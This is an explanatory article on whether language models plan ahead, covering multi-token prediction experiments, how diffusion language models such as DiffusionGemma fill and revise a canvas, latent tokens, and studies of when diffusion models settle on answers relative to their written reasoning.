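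Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two versions of GPT-2 and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) reports that none did better than guessing, even with only two arms of five points each. To confirm that the shortcut caused the failure, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the model the first point of a wrong arm. The model followed that arm to its end, although the goal was on another arm.

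This clearly illustrates the suspicion that a model finds out what it is saying the way a listener does. If it writes 7 and then 2, it writes the 2 only because 7 came up.

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the answer with dummy tokens during training, so the model had to predict every point without seeing the others. This removed the shortcut and let models solve the puzzle, though not consistently. MTP is a milder version of the same idea. From the start, an extra head has to predict the second step while the first is still hidden.

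### Why one extra prediction helps

Huang and colleagues tested this on two arms of five points. A model trained to predict just one token beyond the next reached 100% accuracy after half a million puzzles. However much data they used, the next-token model stayed at 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time, so the difference came entirely from what they had learned.

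Blocking the shortcut doesn't fully explain the result. Huang and colleagues also built puzzles shaped like a branching tree, where every step offers a choice and a simple look-up never gives the answer. Models trained on next-token prediction learned to solve these, and improved with more data and larger sizes. Models trained with MTP still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited.

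For a fuller explanation, they analysed a simplified model with two layers. It reads the small puzzle above as ten tokens: the four links, the goal and the start, or 3 7 6 0 7 2 3 6 0 3. The solution they describe works backwards:

1. In the first layer, each position takes in the token just before it. The last position, which holds the start, takes in the goal, 0. The 0 in the link 6→0 takes in 6.
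2. In the second layer, the last position uses the 0 it has taken in to find the matching 0 among the links, and retrieves the 6 stored there.
3. The model outputs 6.

The network can represent this solution whichever way engineers train it, but next-token training leads away from it. At first the second layer has learned nothing and simply averages over all ten positions. The next-token loss therefore encourages the first layer to attend to places where the answer might be. The answer is never in the position just before the start, because that position always holds the goal. Averaged over random puzzles, giving more weight to the preceding position changes the probability of the right answer at a rate of

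(1/10) × (1/648 − 1/100) ≈ −0.0008

Giving more weight to a position further back changes it at a rate of

(1/10) × (1/648 + 1/400) ≈ +0.0004

Training therefore reduces the weight on the preceding position, which is the one the backward solution needs.

The extra head has an easier task. In this small puzzle, the token after next is the goal, which always comes just before the start. In the simplified model, the extra head also reads directly from the first layer, so its errors reach that layer without passing through the untrained second one. Huang and colleagues credit this cleaner signal for the improvement. The signal steadily increases the weight that the first layer puts on the preceding position. Because the same weight applies throughout the input, the 0 in the link 6→0 also takes in information about the 6 before it. The next-token loss can then teach the second layer to find the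 matching 0.

In this proof, the token that the extra head predicts is already in the prompt, so it was never in doubt. Learning to predict it helps because it trains an operation that the model reuses to find the 6. MTP can therefore make a model better at planning even when the extra head's prediction is not the plan.

The proof makes two large simplifications. The first layer is trained and then frozen before the second is trained, and the finished circuit solves only the hard step. After outputting 6, it would output 6 again instead of 0. Huang and colleagues therefore tested a standard model with eight layers and 25 million parameters on puzzles with five arms. With next-token training, it solved 97% of the training puzzles but only 20% of new ones, the same as guessing among the five arms. With three-token training, it solved 100% of both. When choosing the first step, the three-token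 model attended heavily to the goal, while the next-token model attended mainly to the start.

### How far the advantage extends

Huang and colleagues also tried two harder puzzles. In 3-SAT, the model has to find true-or-false values for seven variables that satisfy 45 conditions at once. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 11, 14, 40 and 97 make 19, because (97 − 40) / (14 − 11) = 19. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved.

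| Tokens predicted in training | 3-SAT | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 60.3 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 60.4 |
| 3 | 69.5 | 63.2 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 82.8 | 62.8 |
| 6 | 82.0 | 63.2 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 64.9 |

MTP brings a very large improvement on 3-SAT but one of less than five points on Countdown. Both puzzles seem to require working out the answer before writing its first token, so the need for planning can't by itself explain why MTP helps much more on 3-SAT. Models trained on next-token prediction already solved most of the Countdown puzzles, which left less room for improvement.

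Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured look-ahead more directly. They trained models of identical design with and without MTP and compressed their hidden states into short codes. Then they calculated the mutual information between the code for everything the model had computed before it began to write and the code for its state at each later token. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

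I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

It is zero if the two are independent. Here, a high value for a distant token means the early computation already had much in common with the state that would later produce that token.

The task mattered more than the training method. In an artificial language with strict grammar, the value fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens, and MTP slowed the fall only slightly. In path-finding puzzles, it stayed high for later steps. On short paths, both kinds of model carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as they would if they worked backwards from the goal.

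Each puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could also check whether a model represented the correct path it did not take. Models trained either way carried more information about that path than about the decoy. MTP narrowed this gap on short paths and widened it on long ones. Accuracy also fell on short paths, from 92% to 88%, and rose on long ones, from 60% to 85%. They found "no consistent differences" between the two kinds of training. A model can evidently get much better at a puzzle without a matching increase in measured look-ahead, although codes this coarse might miss a real change.

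Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, did find a change. They trained small models to write routes through networks of 100 points. They then paired moments in two routes where the next moves differed but the moves two, three or four steps later were the same. If hidden states reflect the later move, the states in such a pair should resemble each other more than random pairs do. The table shows this extra similarity for a randomly generated network. Zero means the states were no more alike than random pairs.

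| Tokens predicted in training | Same move in 2 steps | In 3 steps | In 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

The next-token model shows a slight effect at every distance. With MTP, the effect is several times larger and extends about as far ahead as the model was trained to predict. This is the best evidence here that MTP makes hidden states reflect text further ahead, but it does not show how much the models use that information when they choose a move.

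The same training can also teach a model wrong intermediate steps. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. A model trained to predict two steps ahead learns that A leads to E. Since D also leads to E, the training strengthens the step A→D, which never occurs in the data. In their route networks, the probability of this kind of illegal shortcut rose from 0.000027 with next-token training to 0.000104 with four-token training, and the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.5% to 98.5%. These changes are small, but a single illegal move makes the whole route invalid.

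On real taxi routes through Manhattan, the four-token model produced valid routes 99.7% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the next-token model. It also recovered slightly more often when the researchers forced it to take unexpected turns. But it was worse at telling apart situations that allowed different continuations. Zhong and colleagues reduced the illegal shortcuts by also training each forecast to match the hidden state the model reaches after reading the intervening steps.

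All these comparisons used small models: 5.3 million parameters for 3-SAT, 85 million for Countdown, and at most 300 million in the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues. Most of the tasks were artificial and had a single rule for what counts as a correct continuation, which prose rarely has. Nobody has yet shown that MTP gives a large model the same kind of advantage in writing ordinary text that it gives a small model on the star graph.

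### Heads and probes

A prediction head and a probe can be mathematically identical functions that turn a hidden state into probabilities for a later token, but training them affects the model differently. If a head gives *umbrella* too low a probability during training, the correction also changes how the trunk computes the hidden state at *Take*, whereas correcting a probe changes only the probe. A head may therefore succeed partly because training shaped the model to support its forecast, while a successful probe extracts a forecast from a model that training shaped for something else.

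Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that a probe's score partly reflects what the probe itself has learned to compute, not just what the hidden state contains. The same is true of heads, since each head in Gloeckle and colleagues' design is a full layer that can do a good deal of its own computation. A head's forecast may also have little effect on the next token, as was the case for the rhyme information at the line break in most of Ma and Rui's models.

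Probes can come closer to self-knowledge in one way. Ma and Rui trained theirs on text the models had generated, so the probes learned to predict each model's own words, which an ordinary MTP head does not. The Apple adapters fall between probes and heads because they leave the original model unchanged, as a probe does, but become part of the system that drafts its text. Their training also pushes the states at the placeholders towards those the original model reaches after reading the missing words.

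The difference in look-ahead between MTP and ordinary training is one of degree. Ordinary models already prepare some information for later use and carry traces of upcoming words. MTP can strengthen those traces and extend them to roughly the distance it trains for. Even the jump from 50% to 100% on the star graph is a difference of degree, because the same network can represent the solution under either method, and next-token training does learn to plan on the branching trees, where the shortcut is not available. The one difference in kind is the head, which makes a forecast of later text one of the model's own outputs. Once engineers remove the head, researchers again need a probe to find out what the model foresees.

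## How does a diffusion language model write?

A diffusion language model writes by filling in a block of text over repeated passes, using its predictions of later tokens. Engineers can discard such predictions when a model trained with MTP writes.

The approach began in machine translation, where Gu and colleagues built a system in 2017 that produced all the words of a translated sentence in parallel. In 2019, a method called mask-predict improved the results by repeatedly hiding the least certain words and predicting them again. The first diffusion models for text followed in 2021 (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*), and masked diffusion later became the most common kind.

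### Learning to fill gaps

He, Welleck and Fried (2026), in *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, describe how masked diffusion works. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

1. Take a text and choose at random how many of its tokens to hide, from one token to all of them.
2. Put a special mask token in place of each hidden token, at positions also chosen at random.
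3. Run the model, which gives probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every masked position.
4. Compare these probabilities with the hidden tokens and adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss.

If m tokens are hidden, the loss is the average cost of predicting them:

L = −(1/m) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | visible tokens), with i running over the masked positions

Each term is the same −log p as in next-token training, but the visible tokens can lie on either side of the gap. The network therefore uses attention in both directions, and the hidden state at *an* can draw on *umbrella* as well as *Take*. Depending on how many tokens are hidden, the model may have to predict most of a text from a few words, or a single token from almost the whole text.

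Writing runs the same process in reverse:

1. Start with a canvas, a block of positions that are all masked.
2. Run the model to get probabilities at every masked position.
3. Choose one or more positions to fill, and draw a token for each.
4. Leave those tokens in place and go back to step 2, until no masks remain.

Each pass through the loop is a denoising step. The software can choose which position to fill at random or by confidence, taking the position whose most probable token has the highest probability.

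### A canvas of four tokens

Suppose again that a user says it looks like rain, and the model has four positions for its answer. The table shows the model's predictions at three denoising steps, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Take* 0.90, *Bring* 0.10 | *an* 0.60, *a* 0.30, *your* 0.10 | *umbrella* 0.65, *coat* 0.30, others 0.05 | full stop 0.98, exclamation mark 0.02 |
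| 2 | *Take* (filled) | *an* 0.60, *a* 0.30, *your* 0.10 | *umbrella* 0.65, *coat* 0.30, others 0.05 | full stop (filled) |
| 3 | *Take* (filled) | *a* 0.93, *your* 0.07 | *coat* (filled) | full stop (filled) |

In the first step, the software fills the two positions whose top tokens have the highest probabilities, and draws *Take* and the full stop. Neither token makes an umbrella more or less likely than a coat, so the other predictions stay the same. In the second step, the software fills position 3, because *umbrella* has a probability of 0.65 there and *an* has only 0.60 in the other open position. By chance, it draws *coat*. In the third step, the model takes *coat* as input, and the probability of *an* falls from 0.60 to zero. The software draws *a*, and the answer is "Take a coat."

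If the software had filled positions 2 and 3 together in the second step, it would have drawn each token independently. It would have written "an coat" with probability 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.18, and "a umbrella" with probability 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20. More than a third of the answers would have had the wrong article, for the same reason that separate prediction heads produce "New Angeles". Filling one position first avoids this because the next prediction depends on the token already there. If the noun is filled first, the probability of getting *a* and *coat* is p(coat) × p(a | coat) = 0.30 × 0.93, or 0.28. An ideal model would give the pair the same probability if it filled the article first.

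The repair takes time because a model that fills one position per step needs as many runs as one that writes a token at a time. A diffusion model saves runs only by filling several positions at once. He et al. note that this lowers quality, since the model can't coordinate tokens drawn in the same step.

The one-token-at-a-time model looked like a listener because it might write *umbrella* just because *an* happened to come up. In this example, the diffusion model writes *a* because the noun is *coat*, which is how a speaker would normally explain the choice of article. But the noun still came from a random draw, and in the third step the model received it just as it would have received a word somebody else had put there.

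### Fixed tokens and revisable tokens

In masked diffusion, a token cannot change once it is filled in. If the canvas had been longer and later steps had added "and open it when the rain starts", the model could not have changed *coat* to *umbrella*. Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* describes this as the main weakness of masking.

The alternative is uniform-state diffusion, which hides a word by replacing it with a random token from the vocabulary. Nothing marks the random tokens as noise, so the model has to predict every position at every step, including those that may already be right, and the software can change any of them. The drawback is that the model can't be certain whether a word such as *coat* is a prediction or random noise, whereas every visible word on a masked canvas is part of the answer.

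The choice also affects how much one step can pass to the next. *One Block Ahead* (2026) observes that under masked diffusion, the revealed tokens are the only state that carries over to later computation. A person looking at a half-filled masked canvas would therefore see all the information about the answer that the model takes into its next step. Google's DiffusionGemma does not work this way.

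### How DiffusionGemma works

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. Its engineers made it by further training Gemma 4 26B, a one-token-at-a-time model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for any one token. The account here follows Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) and a study of the model's internal workings by Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

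1. The model processes the prompt from left to right and stores the results.
2. The software fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens from a vocabulary of about 262,000.
3. The model runs over the canvas. Each position can draw on every other position, earlier or later, and on the stored results from the prompt. The output is a set of probabilities for each of the 256 positions.
4. The software draws a candidate token for every position. It keeps the candidates at the most certain positions and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
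5. The model's probabilities go into the next denoising step along with the new canvas, and the loop returns to step 3.

To decide which candidates to keep, the software calculates the entropy of the prediction at each position, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The software sorts the positions from lowest to highest entropy. It keeps a position if the entropies of all the positions before it add up to no more than 0.1.

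In the first step of the umbrella example, the entropies are about 0.10 for the punctuation, 0.33 for the verb, 0.79 for the noun and 0.90 for the article. The software would keep the punctuation, which comes first, and the verb, because the entropy before it is just under 0.10. The entropies before the noun total 0.42, so the software would stop without keeping the noun or the article. This rule picks the same two positions that the example filled first.

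The rule limits mismatches like "an coat", which can arise because separate draws ignore the dependence between tokens. This dependence equals the sum of the tokens' individual entropies minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy is at least as large as the largest individual entropy, so the dependence can't exceed the sum of the other individual entropies, which the software keeps below 0.1. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, each of the two positions has an entropy of 0.69, so the software would keep only one of the two tokens in that step.

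At each step, the software chooses again which tokens to keep. As Engels and colleagues point out, a token kept at one step can disappear at the next if the model's prediction changes. In the technical report's example, the model had to give the answer to a sum before the working, and its top prediction changed from −1 to −15 to the correct −25.

### Self-conditioning

Putting random tokens in the uncertain positions would seem to wipe out whatever the model had predicted there. Self-conditioning prevents this. Every token in the vocabulary has a vector that represents it when the model takes it as input. After each denoising step, the software averages these vectors for every position, weighted by the probabilities that the model has just given to the tokens:

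sᵢ = Σᵥ pᵢ(v) e(v)

Here e(v) is the vector for token v. At the noun's position in the example, the average would be 0.65 times the vector for *umbrella*, plus 0.30 times the vector for *coat*, plus small amounts of the others. A small network adjusts this average, and the model adds the result to the vector of the token now at that position. If the software has put *giraffe* there, the model receives *giraffe* in the next step together with a blend that is mostly *umbrella* and partly *coat*.

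So a forecast can carry over from one step to the next even when no token on the canvas expresses it. Someone who saw only DiffusionGemma's prompt and canvas could not work out its next predictions, even with a second copy of the model. In a one-token-at-a-time model, by contrast, the transcript determines everything that carries over from one step to the next.

The blend could in principle carry much more than a few candidate words. Engels and colleagues tested whether the model needs more than that by letting only the eight most probable tokens at each position shape the blend, with the remaining probability spread evenly over all the others. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, and did equally well when they kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. A short list of candidates for each position is therefore enough for normal performance,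 at least on these tests.

### From one canvas to the next

The software also makes the model's choices less random as it writes. It divides the scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, and gradually lowers the temperature from 0.8 towards 0.4. A lower temperature gives more of the probability to the highest-scoring token, so the model tries more alternatives in early steps and picks the highest-scoring token more often in later ones.

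The loop ends when the average entropy is at most 0.005 and the most probable token at every position is the same as in the previous step. It can run for up to 48 steps but takes about 12 on average, with fewer for code than for ordinary language. The finished text consists of the most probable token at each position.

The model then processes the finished canvas from left to right and adds the results to those it stored for the prompt, after which the text can no longer change. If the answer needs more than 256 tokens, the software sets up another canvas of random tokens, with the self-conditioning reset to zero. DiffusionGemma therefore writes long answers from left to right in blocks, and a forecast it makes while writing one block can affect the next only through the words it led to. *One Block Ahead* describes it as the only known model that combines revisable tokens with writing in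 blocks.

DiffusionGemma learned to write this way in two stages. The first stage replaced a random share of the tokens in each canvas of existing text with random tokens, then trained the model to predict the original token at all 256 positions. In the second stage, the model generated its own text over many denoising steps, and training rewarded good answers and taught the model to reach them in fewer steps. The average number of tokens generated per run of the model rose from about 5 to nearly 20.

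The heads in ordinary MTP learn to predict how other people's sentences continue. In the second stage, DiffusionGemma also learns to predict the kind of text it would itself have produced with more time, starting from a canvas that is still mostly noise.

### How diffusion models compare in late 2026

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time with the same parameters, so the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* could compare the two ways of writing in a single model. The table also shows the original Gemma 4 and Mercury 2, a diffusion model that the company Inception released in February 2026. All were allowed to reason before answering. The scores are percentages.

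| | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 26B | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 91.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 79.4 |
| Short programming problems (HumanEval) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 600 |

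DiffusionGemma scores higher on all four tests when it writes one token at a time. So predicting a whole block together doesn't make this model better at mathematics or science, even though both seem to reward looking ahead. The comparison doesn't show that diffusion is worse in general, because this network began as a one-token-at-a-time model, had fairly short diffusion training, and went through a second stage designed to make it fast. It also writes shorter answers than Gemma 4, which leaves it less room to reason.

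Diffusion's advantage is speed. A run over 256 positions takes only 3.2 times as long as a run for one token. DiffusionGemma is nearly five times as fast as Gemma 4, even when Gemma 4 uses MTP to draft tokens. The advantage shrinks as a server handles more requests at once, and from around 32 requests, Gemma 4 produces more text in total.

In October 2026 Inception released Mercury 3, which is more than forty times the size of the first Mercury. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of tests and runs four to eight times as fast, at over 1,000 tokens per second. Both rivals are built for speed and are not their makers' strongest models. Inception's chief executive, Stefano Ermon, called Mercury 3 "comparable to the Luna and Haiku models" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Inception's Mercury 3*). Diffusion can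 thus match good small models at a much higher speed, but most language models still write one token at a time. The design is also still changing, and Dieleman reports renewed interest in an approach that researchers had largely abandoned after 2023, which adds noise to the vectors representing words instead of swapping the words themselves.

### Do predictions for unwritten positions do any work?

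A masked diffusion model that fills one masked position per step also predicts the others, then discards those predictions. He et al. tested whether the discarded predictions are only a by-product by training a second model in which masked positions could not attend to one another. Each masked position could use the words already in place, but not what the model had computed at other masked positions.

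They compared the two models on Sudoku, Countdown and Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the software filled positions in order of confidence and when it filled them in random order.

| | By confidence, with attention | By confidence, without | Random order, with attention | Random order, without |
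|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 80.2 | 68.1 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| Zebra | 96.9 | 71.5 | 26.6 | 14.3 |
| Countdown | 27.3 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 9.4 |

Cutting attention between masked positions made results worse in every case. This makes sense for Sudoku, where the right digit for one empty cell often depends on which digits could go in several others.

The order of filling made an even larger difference on Sudoku and Zebra puzzles. To fill by confidence, the software compared the predictions at up to eight masked positions and wrote a token at the position with the most confident prediction. On Sudoku, this raised the score of the model without attention from 4.1% to 68.1%. Predictions for unwritten positions can therefore affect the text even when the network doesn't use them, because the software uses them to decide where to write next.

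He et al. call a position a latent token if the model predicts a token there without writing it yet, and the position's hidden state influences the token being written. In a standard masked diffusion model, every masked position except the one being filled is a latent token. The model without attention between masked positions has no latent tokens.

The comparison so far has a weakness. The model without latent tokens also did much less computation, processing only 50 to 60% as many tokens. It might have done worse for that reason alone, or because the two models learned different things in training.

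To vary the number of latent tokens without retraining, He and colleagues used a model in which the masked positions form a queue, and each can attend only to the masked positions ahead of it. If the software moves two other masked positions ahead of the one being filled, the model can use two latent tokens to fill it. The parameters stay the same, so any change in the result must come from what is present while the model writes.

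In most settings, more latent tokens meant more correct answers. The one exception was a model trained on Sudoku puzzles, which showed no strong trend. A model trained to generate complete boards did show one, even when He and colleagues tested it on the same puzzles. They suspect that the difference comes from the training data.

They found a similar effect in ordinary English, using a model that other researchers had trained on web pages. A separate language model scored the generated text by perplexity, which is exp(average −log p), where p is the probability the scoring model gave each token. A perplexity of 48 means that the scoring model was on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely ones. Adding latent tokens lowered perplexity from about 48 to 40, compared with 36.5 for a standard masked diffusion model. Lower perplexity means the text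 was more predictable to the scoring model, which suggests better prose but doesn't guarantee it.

### Latent tokens in a model that writes left to right

Latent tokens don't require diffusion. He and colleagues also built a model that always fills the leftmost gap. Once *Take* is written, the model's input is that word followed by a row of masks. It predicts all the masked positions at once, but the software writes only the first prediction and discards the rest. Once *an* is in place, the model predicts the remaining positions again.

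They compared it with an ordinary one-token-at-a-time model on the same three kinds of puzzle and on generating valid Sudoku boards from scratch. The table also includes results for standard masked diffusion, and all figures are percentages.

| | Ordinary left-to-right | Left-to-right with latent tokens | Diffusion, random order | Diffusion, by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku boards | 27.4 | 78.3 | 40.5 | 86.4 |
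| Sudoku puzzles | 5.5 | 53.6 | 12.1 | 80.2 |
| Zebra | 54.7 | 68.8 | 26.6 | 96.9 |
| Countdown | 2.6 | 8.6 | 17.9 | 27.3 |

On three of the four tasks, the left-to-right model with latent tokens beat diffusion that filled positions in random order. Much of diffusion's lead on these puzzles seems to come from filling the easiest position first.

However, the jump from 27.4% to 78.3% has several possible causes. The new model has extra positions, which give it more computation. Its attention runs in both directions, so the tokens already written can also attend to later ones. It is also trained with a loss on every masked position, not just the next one.

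He and colleagues separated some of these in a further experiment with Sudoku boards of 36 by 36 cells, which were so hard that no model could reliably produce a valid one. They scored each board by how many digits were missing from its rows, columns and blocks. One set of models learned to predict every position in a window of masked tokens. The other set had the same design and windows, but its training loss counted only the next token, so the extra positions still took part in the computation but were not trained to predict their own tokens.

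With the full loss, the boards improved steadily as the window grew, and at 128 positions they were nearly as good as those from diffusion, but with the next-token loss alone they got worse. The benefit therefore depends on training the extra positions to predict the tokens that belong there. Extra room to compute and attention in both directions are not enough to explain it, because both sets of models had them.

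The control leaves open the possibility that training on the extra predictions improved the shared parameters, as it did in the models of Gloeckle and colleagues. That improvement might have remained even if the software had removed the extra positions afterwards. The queue experiment changed only the number of latent tokens present during writing, and this still changed the results. Together, the two experiments make a good case that the positions have to be both trained and present. However, they used different kinds of model, and the models that He and colleagues trained were very small, with between 6 and 46 million parameters.

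Their left-to-right model is a form of MTP that uses latent tokens, and its forecasts are part of the computation that chooses the next token. For example, the position where *umbrella* will go is part of the computation that chooses *an*. Engineers usually drop ordinary MTP heads before the model writes. Even when they keep the heads for speculative decoding, the heads don't change the next-token probabilities, and neither do the placeholders of Samragh and colleagues.

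This brings the model closer to what Anscombe's account requires, since a forecast of later words can now help cause the earlier ones. He and colleagues varied the number of latent tokens and how they trained them, but they did not change what a particular token predicted. A more direct test, similar to Ma and Rui's experiment with rhymes, would be to replace the hidden state at the noun's position with one from a run in which the model was going to write *coat*, and check whether the model then wrote *a* instead of *an*.

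## When does a diffusion model settle what it will say?

A diffusion model predicts every position on its canvas at every denoising step, so researchers can stop it at any point and see what it would output if it had to finish at once. A word may be the top candidate for a position long before the software puts it there. Kim and Choi (2026) time these two events separately in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*. Here, a word *settles* when the top candidate for its position stops changing, and the software *writes* the word when it makes the token permanent.

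### The right answer by the halfway point

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured how early the correct answer appears in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. They had the model solve school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test, reasoning step by step before answering. At each denoising step, they compared the top candidates at the answer's positions with the correct answer, and recorded when they first matched. They left out the problems that the model finally got wrong.

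How early the answer appeared depended on the order in which the software filled positions. With random order, the right answer had ranked first by the halfway point in 97.2% of these problems, compared with 24.2% when the software filled positions by confidence. Putting the word "Answer:" near the end of the canvas raised the confidence-order figure to 75.8%, because the model no longer had to predict where its answer would go.

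The 97.2% calls for caution because the order of filling was not the only difference: random filling could use the whole canvas of 256 positions, while filling by confidence went through it in blocks of 32. Random filling was also less accurate in another comparison on GSM8K, where it got 63.8% of the problems right, against 71.3% for filling by confidence. The model may also change its answer after first matching the correct one. Li and colleagues report up to 99% by halfway on MMLU, where the answer is one of four letters, but a model that kept switching among the letters would probably hit the right one at some point in the first half.

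Stopping the model early is a better test, because the answer has to be right at the moment of stopping. Li and colleagues' Prophet software measures how far the top candidate's score leads the runner-up's at the answer's positions. Once the lead is large enough, Prophet fills all the remaining positions at once. On GSM8K, LLaDA then needed about 160 steps on average instead of 256, and got 77.9% right instead of 77.1%. Dream-7B, a diffusion model adapted from a one-token-at-a-time model, lost only 0.1 points and ran 1.7 times as fast. The speedup was smaller for code, with LLaDA solving HumanEval problems only 1.2 times as fast.

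In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the model has to find the total number of bolts. About halfway through decoding, LLaDA had already written "The answer is 3" at the end of its output, while the positions where it would work out that 2 / 2 = 1 were still masked.

### What "know" means here

Li and colleagues' title says that the models know the answer. Their timing experiment shows that the right token ranks first, but the researchers used an answer key to tell that it was right. To know the answer in a stronger sense, a model would need something internal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

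How early an answer stops changing might indicate whether it is right. When LLaDA got a GSM8K problem wrong, its answer usually kept changing until the last fifth of the steps, which helps to explain why Prophet can stop early without losing accuracy. But Kim and Choi found no such pattern in LaViDa, a diffusion model that answers questions about images. On one set of multiple-choice questions, LaViDa settled on wrong answers almost as early as right ones, with 97.1% of the reasoning still unwritten for wrong answers and 98.5% for right ones. The kind of answer may matter, since LaViDa had to pick a letter and LLaDA had to produce a number.

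Chiu and Liu (2026), in *Probing Functional Correctness in Diffusion Language Models*, trained probes on the hidden states of LLaDA and Dream to predict, at several points during denoising, whether the finished output would be correct. The score in the table is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover the two models.

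| Task | Before any token is written | Best score later |
|---|---|---|
| Structured data (JSON) | 0.78–0.80 | about 0.04 higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.67–0.71 | 0.78–0.82 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.75–0.76 | 0.84–0.87 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 0.61–0.67 | 0.71–0.75 |

The probes scored well even when the canvas was blank, mostly because they were detecting which questions are hard. A probe on an ordinary model, Qwen-2.5-7B, did about as well on most of the tasks from the end of the prompt alone. On the JSON task, Chiu and Liu also started five different drafts for each question and finished only the one that the probe rated highest after one step. Accuracy did not improve, confirming that the early score gave no information about the particular draft.

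The later rise is harder to interpret because much of the answer has been filled in by then, and a probe can pick up what is already there. Chiu and Liu compared the diffusion models with an ordinary model that had not yet written anything, so an ordinary model halfway through its answer might show the same rise. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of diffusion from that of repeated refinement in general.

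On some tasks, a model's certainty can also indicate whether its output is correct. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded the entropy of DiffusionGemma's predictions when the software first accepted each token. On GSM8K, all of the outputs in the lowest-entropy third were correct, compared with 61.8% in the highest-entropy third. On short factual questions, the figures were 87.9% and 91.2%, so DiffusionGemma can evidently be as certain of a false answer as of a true one.

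### Answers that come before their reasons

If an answer settles before the reasoning printed above it, the model cannot have arrived at the answer through that reasoning, at least not in the form the reader sees. LaViDa is an extreme case. Kim and Choi gave it 64 denoising steps for a canvas of 128 positions. On science questions, the answer settled at step 1.9 on average, and the software wrote it at step 12.1. When the answer settled, 96.2% of the positions before it were still unwritten.

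These times depend partly on the software. On a test of finding small details in images, 89.4% of the reasoning was still unwritten when the answer settled. When Kim and Choi made the software fill the canvas in blocks of 8 positions, that share fell to 1.7%, largely because the software did not reach the answer's block until near the end. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 41.9% to 39.8%. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) reports that models of this kind often produced an answer before the seventh step, in over 30% of cases in one setting. When they had enough steps and space, they reasoned more fully before answering.

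Diffusion models can be less accurate when they write the answer before the reasoning. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, gave LLaDA-8B competition mathematics problems and a canvas of 512 positions. In 73.9% of its responses, the model filled in the answer before the median token of the reasoning. They then allowed it to fill only positions within 16 of the leftmost unfilled one, which made it write the reasoning first, and accuracy rose from 27.5% to 35.6%. With 1,024 positions, the model rarely wrote much reasoning after the answer even without the restriction, which raised accuracy by only 0.4 points. Dream wrote almost none of its reasoning after the answer at any canvas length.

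Restricting the order changes many things at once, so Yeom and colleagues also tried delaying only the answer. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions with one position reserved for the answer letter, and prevented the model from filling that position until halfway through generation. For comparison, they delayed a single reasoning token that the model would otherwise have written at about the same time as the letter.

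| | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

So some early answers were premature, and the models would have done better with more of the reasoning in place. This weakens any general claim that a diffusion model has worked out its answer from the start. Li and colleagues counted only problems that the model eventually got right, which is why many of the early answers they found were correct.

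The difficulty of the problem explains part of the difference. Other researchers replaced some of DiffusionGemma's reasoning with random tokens and checked whether the answer changed. On easy problems, the answer tended to settle before the reasoning and to stay the same despite the random tokens. On hard problems, it tended to settle after the reasoning and changed more often. The model seems to settle on an answer early mainly when it can answer without the reasoning.

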